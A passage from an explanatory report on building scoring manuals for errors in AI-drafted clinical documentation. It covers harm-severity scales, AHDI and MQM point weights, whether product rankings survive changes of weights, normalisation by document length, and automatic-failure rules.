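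The boundaries between severity levels are a matter of judgment, and a hospital might reasonably treat any error that could cause temporary harm as critical. That would catch more dangerous notes but also fail more notes for errors that would probably have done little damage. The manual's author should make that choice in advance so that raters don't each make their own.

### Scales for harm that has already happened

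Patient-safety teams have long had scales for grading harm, and a manual's author can borrow from them. NCC MERP (2022), the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, publishes an index with nine categories:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | It reached the patient but caused no harm |
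| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or intervention to prevent it |
| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed intervention to sustain life, such as resuscitation |
| I | Death |

An error can be placed in the harmful categories, E to I, without proof that it caused the harm. NCC MERP's *Two Decades* explains that a revision widened these categories to include errors that "may have contributed to" the harm. The council also added a series of yes-or-no questions that lead the user to a category, such as whether the error reached the patient, whether it harmed the patient and whether the harm was permanent. This is a good model for a scoring manual, because a rater can answer short questions about a case more easily than weigh nine definitions.

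The categories do not suit AI-written drafts because the index grades an error by what happened to the patient, which a rater checking a draft usually cannot know. If a clinician corrects the draft before anyone acts on it, a tenfold overdose and a misspelled drug name both belong in Category B.

Actual harm also depends partly on luck. *What do we mean by moderate or servere harm?*, from the Welsh NHS's Betsi Cadwaladr University Health Board, illustrates two grades of harm with the same mistake, giving a patient a drug despite an allergy in their notes. The harm is moderate if the patient recovers after four or more days in hospital, and severe if the reaction causes brain damage. Under the Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *What was the extent of harm to the patient?*, staff report the harm that remains after they have discovered the incident and tried to limit the damage, so a quick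 response can lower the grade. That is reasonable for an incident report, but in a scoring manual it would mean that a product lost fewer points for the same wrong dose at a hospital where nurses noticed it sooner.

A manual that borrows one of these scales therefore has to replace actual harm with potential harm.

### Potential harm in emergency summaries

Williams, Bains and colleagues made that change to a scale from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025). They had GPT-4 and an older model, GPT-3.5, summarise the doctor's note from each of 100 randomly sampled visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary. Only 33 of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, while 10 contained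 inaccuracies, 42 contained hallucinations and 47 left out relevant information.

A senior emergency physician then scored each of GPT-4's errors for the harm it could do:

- 0: none
- 1: distress or inconvenience
- 2: additional treatment
- 3: temporary harm
- 4: permanent harm
- 5: lifelong injury or disfigurement
- 6: severe permanent harm
- 7: death

The average score was 0.57, so the typical error had little potential to cause harm. Three errors scored 4 or more. The worst, which scored 6, was a statement that the patient had vertigo, probably caused by a stroke, when the diagnosis was a migraine. The other two each scored 4. One summary did not mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and another omitted a measurement of the patient's eye pressure.

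The average is a poor measure of these rare errors. Williams and colleagues list 122 errors in GPT-4's summaries, and removing the three worst would lower the average only to about 0.47. Averaging also gives one death the same weight as seven inconveniences, because it counts every step on the scale as the same size. A hospital would learn more from the number of errors at each level.

Levels 4 and 5 of the scale overlap, a flaw that a manual should not copy. The full descriptions of both include lifelong bodily or psychological injury, so two careful raters could give the same error different scores. After the residents found the errors, only one physician scored them, so the study cannot show how much the overlap matters.

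The study's design may also have contributed to the worst error. To protect privacy, the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, and sometimes other text with them. GPT-4 filled some of the gaps with guesses, including the stroke. Complete notes would not have these gaps, though a scribe faces similar ones when answers in a recording are inaudible.

Williams and colleagues got a different result from Asgari and colleagues on which errors are most harmful. In their emergency study, hallucinations had the lowest average harm score, 0.42, against 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Williams and colleagues classed statements that contradicted the original note as inaccuracies, while Asgari's doctors classed them as hallucinations. The hallucinations in the emergency study also included standard advice, such as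 when to come back to hospital, which was often appropriate for the patient even though the doctor had not written it down. A manual should therefore have raters grade each error individually rather than assume that fabrications are always worse than omissions, or the reverse.

### How existing schemes word their grades

AHDI uses three grades, as do Fox and colleagues, while Asgari and colleagues use two. The wording of the highest grade matters most because it determines which errors count as dangerous.

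| Scheme | Highest grade | Middle grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHDI | Critical: "have the potential to affect patient safety, care, or treatment" | Noncritical: "impact the integrity of a document but do not change the intended meaning" | Minor: no impact on safety, care, treatment or the document's integrity |
| Fox and colleagues | Critical: "would plausibly change clinical action or safety" | Supporting: "degrades the record without changing what happens next" | Peripheral: "no plausible consequence" |
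| Asgari and colleagues | Major: "could change the diagnosis or management of the patient" | None | Minor: all other errors |

AHDI defines its highest grade inconsistently. The wording in the table, which covers potential harm, comes from the manual's overview of error categories. The formal definition that follows describes a critical error as one that "adversely impacts patient safety" or "alters the patient's care or treatment", with no mention of potential. AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Specialist Quality Review*, a sample policy for hospitals to adapt, again includes "has the potential to".

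If only errors that have caused harm count as critical, a rater who finds a wrong dose before anyone has acted on it cannot call it critical. AHDI almost certainly does not intend this, since its list of critical errors includes any wrong dose. A new manual should refer to potential harm throughout.

"Potential" alone is too broad, though, for the same reason that the table of severity and likelihood needed a column for remote harm. "Would plausibly change" is better because the rater has to describe a believable chain of events. Written definitions are worth the effort. Fox and colleagues found that two AI models agreed on severity barely more than chance without written definitions, and much better with them.

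AHDI's critical grade also covers errors that affect billing, break privacy law or create legal risk. If a letter sent to the wrong doctor gets the same grade as a wrong insulin dose, the number of critical errors no longer measures danger to patients. Hospitals still have good reason to care about misdirected letters, so the manual can give privacy and billing errors their own label.

Another difficulty is that AHDI lists critical errors by type. Its examples of a wrong laboratory value include a chloride of 95 instead of 97, a difference that few doctors would act on. Replacing a drug's brand name with its generic name is also critical, although for most drugs the patient would get the same medicine. The noncritical list includes punctuation errors that change the meaning, such as "Let's eat Grandma", even though noncritical errors are supposed to leave the meaning unchanged.

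A list of error types saves time because the rater can look up "wrong dose" without having to think through the consequences. It probably works best as a starting point, with a default grade for each type that the rater can raise or lower by writing one sentence about what the error could do to this patient.

Fox and colleagues defined their grades by consequence instead. Of the 617 graded findings, 476 (77%) were critical, 140 supporting and one peripheral. The AI reviewers had already discarded most of the less important candidates, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of scribe errors are dangerous. In clinicians' own notes from one public dataset, about a third of the discrepancies with the transcripts (345 of 1,030) were critical. A hospital that compares the share of critical errors across products needs to know what the reviewers discarded before grading.

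The census also shows that "important" and "harmful" are different judgments. The AI reviewers rated each finding's importance separately from its severity. They rated only two of the 44 invented calendar dates as highly important, yet 12 of the 44 were critical under the written definitions. Raters asked only how important an error is might judge either its importance or its potential harm.

### The same error in a different patient

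The false aspirin allergy in the census was critical because the patient had chest pain and might have needed aspirin urgently.

If the same false allergy appeared in the note of a healthy 24-year-old with athlete's foot, the patient would have no immediate need for aspirin. The error could cause harm only if the patient developed a condition that calls for aspirin before anyone corrected the record. In the illustrative table, the worst harm is still death, but its likelihood falls from possible to remote, and the grade falls from critical to moderate.

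An allergy can stay in a patient's record for decades and appear each time someone prescribes a medicine, whereas few people will look again at the date a cough started. The manual should therefore tell raters to consider later readers when an error concerns an allergy, a current medicine or a long-term diagnosis. It should let them grade such an error as minor only if it leaves the meaning intact.

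The harm from an omission also depends on the patient. One of the emergency summaries left out that the patient was taking oestrogen, which raises the risk of blood clots. This could matter a great deal for someone with a swollen calf and hardly at all for someone with a sprained wrist. The wrong occupation was harmless in the note about the chest infection, but if a note describes a breathless former shipyard worker as a retired clerk, the next doctor may not think of asbestos.

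To grade errors this way, raters need to know something about the patient. The recording may be enough, but a rater who hears only that the doctor is continuing "the usual tablets" will also need the medication list. Raters should use the conditions, medicines and plans in the source, and should not raise a grade because the patient might have an illness that nobody has mentioned. Long-lasting facts such as allergies are the exception, and the rule above covers them.

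### From an error to a grade

A rater can get from an error to a grade with five questions:

1. **Who will use this part of the document, and what could the error lead them to do or fail to do?** Assume that nobody corrects it. If it would make no difference to anyone's understanding or actions, the grade is minor.
2. **What is the worst harm that this patient could realistically suffer as a result?** This gives the row of the table.
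3. **Would the harm follow from ordinary use of the document, or would it take one further slip, or several?** This gives the column, and the table then gives the grade.
4. **Is this a lasting fact, such as an allergy, that will guide later care?** If so, the grade is at least moderate.
5. **Would a busy reader notice the mistake?** The rater records the answer separately and leaves the grade as it is.

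The rater should write down the answers to the second and third questions in a few words, such as "throat swelling; next prescriber relies on allergy list". Another clinician can then see whether they disagree about the harm or about its likelihood.

In the second note about the chest infection, the missing penicillin allergy is a critical error. The next doctor to prescribe an antibiotic would rely on the allergy entry and might choose penicillin, which could make the patient's throat swell badly enough to kill him. The X-ray error is also critical because the harm could be fatal, even though it would take one further mistake. If reception fails to book the X-ray, the next doctor believes it has been done and nobody asks for the result, a tumour behind the infection could go unnoticed.

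The missing advice about the ambulance is harder to grade because its severity depends on where the note goes. The doctor gave the patient this advice, so if the note only goes into the practice's records, the omission would hurt him only after several more mistakes, and the grade is moderate. If the practice also sends him the note as his written instructions, he may check it when his breathing gets worse at night, and the same omission is critical.

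## How many points each error costs

After a rater has graded an error, the manual converts the grade into points. The general formula has two weights, one for the type of error and one for its severity:

Total deduction = the sum, over all errors, of type weight × severity weight

Translators have used this formula for years in MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a framework for scoring translations by their errors. The European Parliament, for example, multiplies the number of errors of each type by the weights for error type and severity, then adds up the penalties. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to MQM, gives every error type a weight of one by default, so only severity affects the penalty for each error.

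AHDI has no separate type weight. Its manual lists the errors that belong to each grade, and the grade sets the points.

| Grade | Points | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | Xanax for Zantac; milligrams for micrograms; left for right |
| Noncritical | 1 | A misspelled drug name; "gate" for "gait"; "complete" for "completed" |
| Minor | 0.25 or 0.5, or no deduction and feedback only | "their" for "there"; the same sentence twice |

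Suppose the furosemide note that halves the dose also misspells the manufacturer's name and repeats a sentence. It loses 3 points for the dose, 1 for the misspelling and 0.25 for the repetition, a total of 4.25.

AHDI prefers feedback to a deduction for occasional slips that don't affect the document's integrity. Organisations that do deduct points for them can decide how many a document may contain before its integrity suffers. Raters checking an AI scribe should record these slips even if they deduct no points, so the developer can fix them.

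AHDI says the points reflect an error's possible consequences, but it does not explain why it deducts three for a critical error. With a pass mark of 98, any deduction above two would also fail a note with a single critical error. Deducting three points therefore works well as a way to fail the note but is less convincing as a measure of harm.

### What the ratio means

The weights set how many errors of one kind equal one error of another. If a manual deducts three points for a critical error and one for a noncritical error, three misspelled drug names lower the score as much as one wrong dose.

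Published MQM weights vary. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) gives the default weights as 0 for matters of preference, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. It recommends exponential steps because risk rises steeply from one grade to the next. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (Qian, Orăsan and colleagues, 2024) uses 1, 5 and 10 for the same three grades of error and also attributes these weights to MQM.

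*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on questions that primary care doctors had put to specialists. It gave mild harms a weight of 1, moderate harms 8 and severe harms 24.

| Weights, lowest to highest grade | Middle-grade errors equal to one in the highest grade | Lowest-grade errors equal to one in the highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| AHDI: 0.25, 1, 3 | 3 | 12 |
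| AHDI: 0.5, 1, 3 | 3 | 6 |
| MQM: 1, 5, 10 | 2 | 10 |
| MQM: 1, 5, 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Wu and colleagues: 1, 8, 24 | 3 | 24 |

Relative to its middle grade of error, AHDI penalizes critical errors more heavily than the 1, 5, 10 version of MQM does. A critical error equals three noncritical errors, the middle grade, under AHDI, but only two major errors under that version of MQM. AHDI looks far more lenient if its three noncritical errors are compared with the 10 or 25 minor errors that equal a critical one under MQM, but minor errors are below MQM's middle grade.

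Draper and colleagues show how much the choice of deductions matters by scoring the same errors in two ways. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and the researchers averaged the ratings. The first score uses that average as the deduction, so a fatal error loses 2.5 times as many points as a negligible one, which rates 2. The second uses an exponential formula that deducts 0, 4.67, 17.4, 51.9 and 146 points for the five levels. Under this formula, a fatal error loses 31 times as many points as a negligible one.

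Because deductions rise so steeply with severity, the order of the arithmetic matters. If two doctors rate an error 5 and two rate it 3, the average rating is 4 and the exponential deduction is 51.9 points. Converting each rating to points first and then averaging gives 81.5. A manual that combines several raters' grades has to specify whether to average or convert first.

### Can small errors add up to a dangerous one?

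A doctor who finds thirty small errors in a note will read it more slowly and may stop trusting the parts that are right. Adding up the deductions counts these errors along with the serious ones, and anyone can trace the total back to the errors behind it. Using every error the raters found also helps because critical errors may be so rare that a hospital would have to check hundreds of notes before it could compare two products on those alone.

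The objection to adding up deductions is that fewer errors of one kind can offset more of another. Under AHDI's values, a developer could remove twelve repeated sentences, introduce one wrong insulin dose and keep the same total, though few patients would accept that trade. Adding deductions also doesn't account for how errors combine. A note that leaves out a patient's kidney disease and wrongly lists ibuprofen, which can damage failing kidneys, is more dangerous than two notes that each contain one of those errors.

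A higher ratio solves much of the first problem. If notes hardly ever contain more than 20 minor errors, a weight of 25 ensures that one critical error outweighs all the minor errors in a typical note. But it makes the score depend heavily on the rater's hardest decision, which is whether an error belongs in the highest grade. Moving an error from the middle grade to the highest adds two points to the deduction under AHDI and 20 under MQM's default. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a large study of machine translation, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) dropped the critical grade because they expected the distinction between major and critical errors to be highly subjective.

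Another approach is to cap the score of anything that contains a severe error. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), which scores AI that plays the patient in mental health interviews, starts from 5 and subtracts 0.8 for a minor error in the clinical facts, 1.8 for a material one and 3 for a severe one. It subtracts another 0.2 for each further conversation turn that contains an error. Any severe error caps the score at 2.

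The cap has less effect than it seems to, because a severe error in the clinical facts already lowers the score to 2 by itself. Four minor errors in separate turns lower it to 1.2, which is below the score for one severe error. To prevent this, the scheme would also need a minimum score for interviews without a severe error, so that they never score below interviews with one.

A simpler solution is to report critical errors separately, as the scribe company DeepScribe does in *DeepScore* (Oleson, 2024). In a test set of 100 notes, 100% of the medical facts were free of critical defects and 95.9% were free of major or critical ones. DeepScribe averaged these figures with four others, such as the share of notes that clinicians left largely unedited, to get a composite of 95.4%.

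The composite gives all six figures the same weight, which Oleson acknowledges is a subjective choice. This averaging undoes much of the benefit of deducting more for critical errors. If one more fact in every hundred had a critical error, the composite would fall by only about half a point, and a three-point rise in the share of largely unedited notes would cancel the drop. A manual can avoid this problem by listing the number of critical errors beside the total and comparing products on that number first.

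### Where the weights come from

Most manuals will probably start with weights borrowed from an earlier scoring scheme. In *LQM* (2026), Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues scored Arabic translations with MQM's severity penalties of 1, 5 and 25 points and gave every error type a weight of one. Borrowing makes results easier to compare with earlier work, but it assumes that the weights suited their original purpose and that the new purpose is similar. That similarity is doubtful when weights from translation are applied to errors in drug doses.

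**Expert consensus.** In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. *The complication sum score* describes a Delphi study on treatment for oesophageal cancer. Surgeons, oncologists, dietitians, specialist nurses and other professionals weighted each complication from 0 to 100 for its impact on the patient. In the second round they saw the group's median and the spread of the answers. The study ended when the participants agreed or their answers stopped changing.

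The same method would work for documentation errors and would at least produce weights that clinicians recognise. However, it assumes that people can judge harm as a quantity, so that an error weighted 80 is twice as bad as one weighted 40. Panellists may also agree in the second round partly because they defer to the median. The cancer panel consisted of professionals, so its weights reflect their view of what patients suffer.

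**Overall judgements.** Researchers can derive weights from the overall marks clinicians give to whole notes, instead of asking clinicians for the weights directly. Translation research gives a hint of what they might find. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), the overall score was more strongly related to the number of major errors (−0.52) than to missing content (−0.45) or the number of minor errors (−0.20). Getting weights from such data would take a regression, which estimates how much each additional error lowers the mark.

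Fitting weights to clinicians' overall marks assumes that those marks are right. If clinicians give high marks to a well-organised note with a wrong dose, the fitted weight for wrong doses will be too low. Rare errors are also hard to weight. GPT-4's emergency summaries contained only three errors of the most harmful kind, too few to give a reliable weight.

**Estimated harm.** The most direct way to set weights is to estimate how much each error harms patients. AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025) combines ten hospital complications into one score. For each complication, AHRQ used insurance claims to estimate how much more likely patients were to suffer various harms afterwards, then multiplied each increase in probability by a value for how bad that harm is from the patient's perspective. The resulting weights range from 0.057 for postoperative bleeding to 0.358 for kidney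 injury requiring dialysis.

AHRQ then multiplies the harm weight by a second weight for how common the complication is. Dialysis makes up only 5% of the composite because it is rare, while pressure ulcers, with a harm weight of 0.308, make up 22%. A scoring manual should leave out this second step. Raters already count every error, so common errors lead to a larger total deduction anyway.

Setting weights by harm requires tracing harm back to the event that caused it. AHRQ used two years of Medicare claims to do this for pressure ulcers. To do the same for AI-written notes, a hospital would have to find errors that clinicians had missed, leave them in the record and follow the patients, which no ethics committee would allow. It could study errors discovered long after the visit, but those errors would not be typical.

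Some researchers choose weights by how consistently they rank products. Wu and colleagues tried a grid of weights and compared each set's ranking of AI models with the rankings from neighbouring sets. They chose 1, 8 and 24, the lowest weights with a Kendall's tau of 0.95, which means that about 39 of every 40 pairs of models stay in the same order. Freitag and colleagues fixed a minor error at 1, tried values from 1 to 10 for a major one and chose 5, which best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart.

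Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the weights are right. A scheme that gave points only for correct spelling might rank products consistently.

### Testing whether the order survives

Since no method gives the one correct set of weights, a hospital comparing products should check whether the winner depends on the set it chose. Here are two invented scribes, each tested on the same 200 consultations:

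| | Scribe X | Scribe Y |
|---|---|---|
| Critical errors | 6 | 2 |
| Lesser errors | 20 | 36 |
| Total deduction at 3 and 1 points | 38 | 42 |
| Total deduction at 10 and 1 points | 80 | 56 |
| Total deduction at 25 and 1 points | 170 | 86 |

Scribe X has four more critical errors than Scribe Y and 16 fewer lesser ones, so their totals are equal when a critical error carries 16 ÷ 4 = 4 times the deduction of a lesser one. X wins with a ratio of 3, and Y wins easily with a ratio of 10 or 25. The hospital therefore only has to decide whether a critical error is worse than four lesser ones, and a committee that can't agree on a number between 10 and 25 may agree on that immediately.

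With three grades, a reviewer can first check whether the choice of weights could change which product scores best. The check compares the products' counts of critical errors, of critical and moderate errors together, and of all errors. A product with the lowest figure on all three counts scores best under any weights that rise with severity. X and Y fail a two-grade version of this check because X has fewer errors overall but more critical ones.

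The difference in critical errors could also be due to chance. If two equally safe scribes made eight critical errors between them, the split would be six to two or more uneven about 29% of the time. A hospital that prefers Y for its safety would be wise to test both scribes on more consultations first.

Real rankings can change less than the invented one when the weights change. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations, two by people and eight by machines. One of the human sets lost more points for minor errors than any other set, yet it came second overall because it had so few major errors. If major and minor errors deducted the same number of points, which means dividing the published major-error scores by five, the human translations would still take the top two places and the same two machines would still come last. The six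 machines in between would all change places, but the gaps between them are tiny.

In a 2024 paper, Qian and colleagues tested four sets of weights for MQM, using errors that two translators had marked in English translations of Chinese social media posts. For each set, they drew two random samples of 5,000 translations, ranked the scores in each sample and measured how similar the two rankings were, repeating this 1,000 times. The similarity, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.27 for weights of 1, 5 and 10, and about 0.05 for each of the other three sets (1, 3, 9; 1, 5, 15; and 1, 5, 25).

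Qian and colleagues concluded that 1, 5 and 10 were the most stable weights. This only weakly supports using them in a medical manual, because all four values are low and the test ranked individual translations, whereas a hospital wants to rank products. The size of the gap is also odd, because raising the deduction for a critical error from 10 to 15 cannot change the order of any two translations that have one error each. The resampling method may therefore explain the result more than the weights do.

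Weights matter most when money or a pass mark depends on the score. *The problem with composite indicators* warns that a hospital might get almost any rank if the weights were changed. It notes that the original PSI 90, a patient safety composite that favoured common complications, gave pressure ulcers 18 times the weight of postoperative hip fractures. In *Using Harm‐Based Weights for the AHRQ Patient Safety for Selected Indicators Composite*, Chen, Rosen and colleagues (2016) compared that version with one weighted by harm in 132 US veterans' hospitals. They found that 5% of the hospitals changed category in public reports, but 15% would have faced different financial penalties.

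### Weighting by type of error

The examples so far weight errors by severity. *Beyond Report Imitation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which scores AI-written ultrasound reports, also weights them by type. An AI judge compares each report with a list of findings visible in the images. Key findings have a weight of 3, other visible findings 2 and optional ones 1. Each report gets separate scores out of 100 for missed findings, wrong statements (misdiagnosis) and unsupported additions (overdiagnosis), which have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in the final score.

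If the list has one finding of each priority, the weights add up to 6. A report that misses only the key finding then loses half of its score for missed findings, which takes 20 points off the final score. Missing only the optional finding takes off about 7 points.

Yang and colleagues tested five AI models, and their published scores allow a check of the type weights. Their own model, CAMEO, had the best result on all three parts, so it comes first under any weights. Second place is less secure:

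| Model | Missed findings | Misdiagnosis | Overdiagnosis | Final score | Final score with 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEO | 56.36 | 82.90 | 90.53 | 74.20 | 79.3 |
| EchoVLM | 29.28 | 77.41 | 64.87 | 55.02 | 60.4 |
| Lingshu-32B | 26.31 | 69.35 | 75.48 | 53.66 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.25 | 70.39 | 73.26 | 53.05 | 60.3 |
| LLaVA-Med | 22.35 | 65.28 | 69.64 | 49.19 | 56.3 |

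In the last column, which swaps the weights for missed findings and overdiagnosis, Lingshu-32B overtakes EchoVLM. A buyer choosing between those two would have to decide whether a missed finding is worse than an invented one. Yang and colleagues give missed findings priority but don't explain how they chose 0.40. The final score correlated fairly well (0.70) with one radiologist's ratings of 30 CAMEO reports, but they did not test whether other weights would have done better.

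Weighting errors by type makes more sense in a scheme like this one, which uses fixed categories, than in a manual whose raters grade each error by the harm it could cause. If a rater has already graded a missed allergy as critical because of the harm it could cause, an extra weight for omissions deducts points for the same harm twice. There is also little basis for choosing the extra weight, because the evidence from consultation notes and emergency summaries conflicts on whether omissions or fabrications do more harm.

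A type weight can reasonably reduce the deduction for errors that software can correct. Freitag and colleagues deducted only 0.1 points for minor punctuation errors, partly because software can correct them, but kept the full five-point deduction for punctuation errors that change the meaning.

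## From deductions to a document score and a pass mark

Suppose the woman with heart failure goes into hospital, and an AI scribe drafts her discharge summary. The summary is 206 lines long and contains one error, the same halved furosemide dose as before, which loses three points. AHDI describes two ways to turn that deduction into a score, and they lead to opposite decisions for this summary.

The first method subtracts the points from 100. As with her consultation note, the score is 97, just below the pass mark of 98. The second method divides the points by the number of lines:

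100 − (3 ÷ 206 × 100) = 98.5

Now the summary passes with the wrong dose in it.

| Document with one wrong dose | Subtracting from 100 | Dividing by lines |
|---|---|---|
| 30-line letter | 97, fails | 90, fails |
| 150-line report | 97, fails | 98, passes |
| 206-line discharge summary | 97, fails | 98.5, passes |

If each critical error deducts three points, any document of 150 lines or more can contain one critical error and still pass, and a document of 300 lines can contain two.

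AHDI lists this as a drawback of dividing by length. Another is that one critical error in a very short document pulls down the average of several reviews. The advantage is a more accurate picture of a transcriptionist's skills. AHDI says subtracting from 100 "supports the values of quality delivery", but this method can misjudge staff whose documents differ greatly in length. Someone who types long surgical reports has more chances to make errors than someone who types short letters.

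These arguments are largely about fairness to staff, which matters less for software. A patient who takes half her dose is harmed just as much if her summary is long. Dividing by length also rewards padding. If a scribe stretches a 100-line note with one wrong dose to 150 lines, its score rises from 97 to 98 and it passes with the error uncorrected. Subtracting from 100 is therefore better for deciding whether to accept a single document. Dividing by length is more useful for comparing rates of lesser errors across documents of different lengths.

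AHDI's sample worksheet for the length method requires 98.5 instead of 98, which raises the cut-off from 150 lines to 200. The discharge summary would still pass. AHDI recommends the 98 mark for documents that transcriptionists and human scribes produce, so a hospital should have its own reason for applying it to AI drafts.

### Dividing by words

MQM, the translation framework, adjusts for length in a similar way but counts words:

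Score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ words)

With MQM's default weights, a 400-word consultation note might lose 25 points for a wrong dose, 5 for a missing follow-up date and 1 for each of two spelling mistakes, a total of 32. Its score would be 100 × (1 − 32 ÷ 400) = 92. Lommel and colleagues use 99 as a typical pass mark for this formula. A 400-word note can then lose no more than four points, so the missing follow-up date alone would fail it.

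The high weight for critical errors makes a long document that contains one less likely to pass, but it can still pass. With a 25-point deduction, a document whose only error is a critical one reaches 99 once it has 2,500 words. With AHDI's three-point deduction, 300 words would be enough. Very short texts can score below zero, which is why Magdy and colleagues set the minimum at zero. Without that minimum, a 20-word patient instruction containing one critical error would score −25.

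A manual that borrows the formula also has to specify which words to count. Translators usually count the source text, which is roughly as long as the translation. The source for a consultation note might be a 3,000-word transcript, and dividing by that would raise the example note's score from 92 to 98.9. Padding a note would no longer raise its score, but the pass mark would have to be much stricter, and scores would depend on how much the doctor and patient talked.

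### Making the scores easier to read

Scores from this formula tend to cluster just below 100. In an example from Lommel and colleagues, a client for legal translations needs 99.5, while a client for technical help written by other users might accept 97.2. The second client allows more than five times as many penalty points per word, which few people would guess from the scores.

The rescaled version, called calibrated in MQM, spreads these scores out. Whoever writes the manual first decides how many penalty points are acceptable per 1,000 words, then chooses a convenient number for the pass mark. In the paper's example, 20 penalty points are acceptable and the pass mark is 85. The 15 points between 85 and 100 therefore represent 20 penalty points, which gives a scaling factor of 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A text with a raw score of 98.44 has 15.6 penalty points per 1,000 words. Multiplying by 0.75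 gives 11.7, so the rescaled score is 100 − 11.7 = 88.3.

On the same scale, the 400-word note with the wrong dose has 80 penalty points per 1,000 words, and its score falls from 92 to 40. The note fails on both scales, because rescaling does not change which documents pass. A hospital could use rescaling to give discharge summaries and internal notes the same pass mark of 85 while allowing fewer errors in the summaries. It would need to publish both allowances, or readers would assume that a score of 85 allows the same number of errors in both.

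Someone still has to set the number of acceptable points. Lommel and colleagues describe an organisation that derived it from past decisions. Its evaluators had marked errors in translations and separately judged whether each translation was acceptable. Some translations with two or three errors had failed, and others with twenty had passed. The organisation calculated the average number of errors at which translations became unacceptable, looked for weights and thresholds that came close to that average, and tested them on live work. A hospital could do the same with notes that clinicians have accepted or rejected, provided that it first checked those notes against the recordings. Otherwise, errors that the clinicians had missed would distort the pass mark.

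### A curve for longer documents

Both versions so far allow a text twice as long to have twice as many errors. A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that its evaluators did not judge texts this way. They would fail a one-page sample for one major error and a seven-page sample for three or four, although the formula allowed seven.

Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, replace the straight line with a logarithmic curve, which rises quickly at first and then flattens:

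Acceptable points = a × ln(1 + b × words)

The client sets the two constants by deciding how many points to accept at two document lengths. If the client accepts two points in 250 words and five in 1,000, then a is 3.688 and b is 0.00288. The curve then allows 8.4 points in a 3,000-word document, whereas a fixed rate of five points per 1,000 words would allow 15. A 3,000-word document with nine points would therefore fail under the curve, although it would pass at the fixed rate.

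The evidence for the curve is thin. Gladkoff and colleagues asked quality managers at three companies how many minor errors they would accept in samples of different lengths, and told them not to calculate. The paper reports how well the curve fits for only one manager's answers, which it matches far better than a straight line does. But that manager accepted exactly one error per page in samples of two to five pages, and became stricter only for longer ones. At 250 words a page, most consultation notes are shorter than five pages, so the curve would make little difference to them.

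*Beyond linearity* (Pantcheva, 2023) reports a larger study, in which the translation company RWS analysed 8,000 reviews. Among samples that reviewers rated 80 for overall quality, those under 500 words had about 15 penalty points per standard length, while those of 2,000 to 4,000 words had only 8. Reviewers may well be more tolerant of short texts. The conversion to a standard length could also explain part of the gap, because a single five-point error in 333 words becomes 15 points per 1,000.

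A curve based on what readers tolerate makes sense for misspellings and repeated sentences, because readers lose trust as these accumulate. It doesn't apply to a wrong dose, which is equally dangerous wherever it appears in the document. Gladkoff and colleagues built their curve on minor errors and acknowledge that it may suit major ones less well.

### Automatic failure

Under an automatic failure rule, a document fails if it contains one specified error, whatever its total score. Lommel and colleagues note that many translation systems fail a text for a single critical error. Subtracting from 100 has the same effect under AHDI's values, but only because the deduction for a critical error happens to take the score below the pass mark. If a hospital lowered the pass mark to 95, or divided deductions by document length, a document with a critical error could pass without anyone having decided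 to allow it. A manual should therefore state explicitly that a document with a critical error fails.

Benchmarks for medical AI define such rules in different ways. *GAPS* (2025), a test of AI clinicians, adds credit for correct points, subtracts penalties for errors, and sets the whole score to zero for any error of the highest severity. *TeleMedBench* (2026), which tests AI in online consultations, fails the whole consultation if a recommendation contains a substantive error. It tolerates some omissions, so a consultation may pass without a routine outpatient referral, but not without an urgent one.

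Setting a failed document's score to zero discards information. A note with one wrong dose and no other errors gets the same score as one with six wrong drugs, so a developer trying to improve the product can't use the score to tell them apart. It is better to keep the deduction score and record the failure beside it.

In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) apply a failure rule to part of a rating scale. They had AI models write second opinions on 300 published hospital cases. Physicians rated reports on 110 of the cases, and an AI judge, calibrated against the physicians' ratings, scored reports on the rest. Each report gets a score from 0 to 3 on each of eight criteria, including factual accuracy, reasoning, management and safety. If a report includes a clinically significant fact that is not in the case, such as an invented test result, it gets 0 for factual accuracy, and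 any conclusion or plan based on that fact gets at most 1.

The rule is meant to stop coherent reasoning, completeness or good formatting from making up for a critical factual error, as happened when the furosemide note with the wrong dose scored 42 out of 45 on a rating scale. It prevents this in the accuracy score but only partly in the average. Suppose a report deserves 3 on everything except for one invented fact that nothing else relies on. Its average is 21 ÷ 8 = 2.63, which is higher than the average for seven of the eight AI models in the benchmark. The average drops sharply only when the invented fact also affects other criteria. If the reasoning, the diagnoses considered, the conclusion and the management plan all depend on it, and it also makes treatment unsafe, the average is at most 11 ÷ 8 = 1.38.

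Bokov and colleagues also word the trigger for a zero in two ways. In the paper, any clinically significant fabricated fact triggers it, while in the physicians' instructions the fact must affect the diagnosis, conclusion or management. A rater who finds an invented normal potassium result that the report never uses could give 0 under the first wording and 1 under the second. Raters need a single definition of any error that can decide the result by itself.

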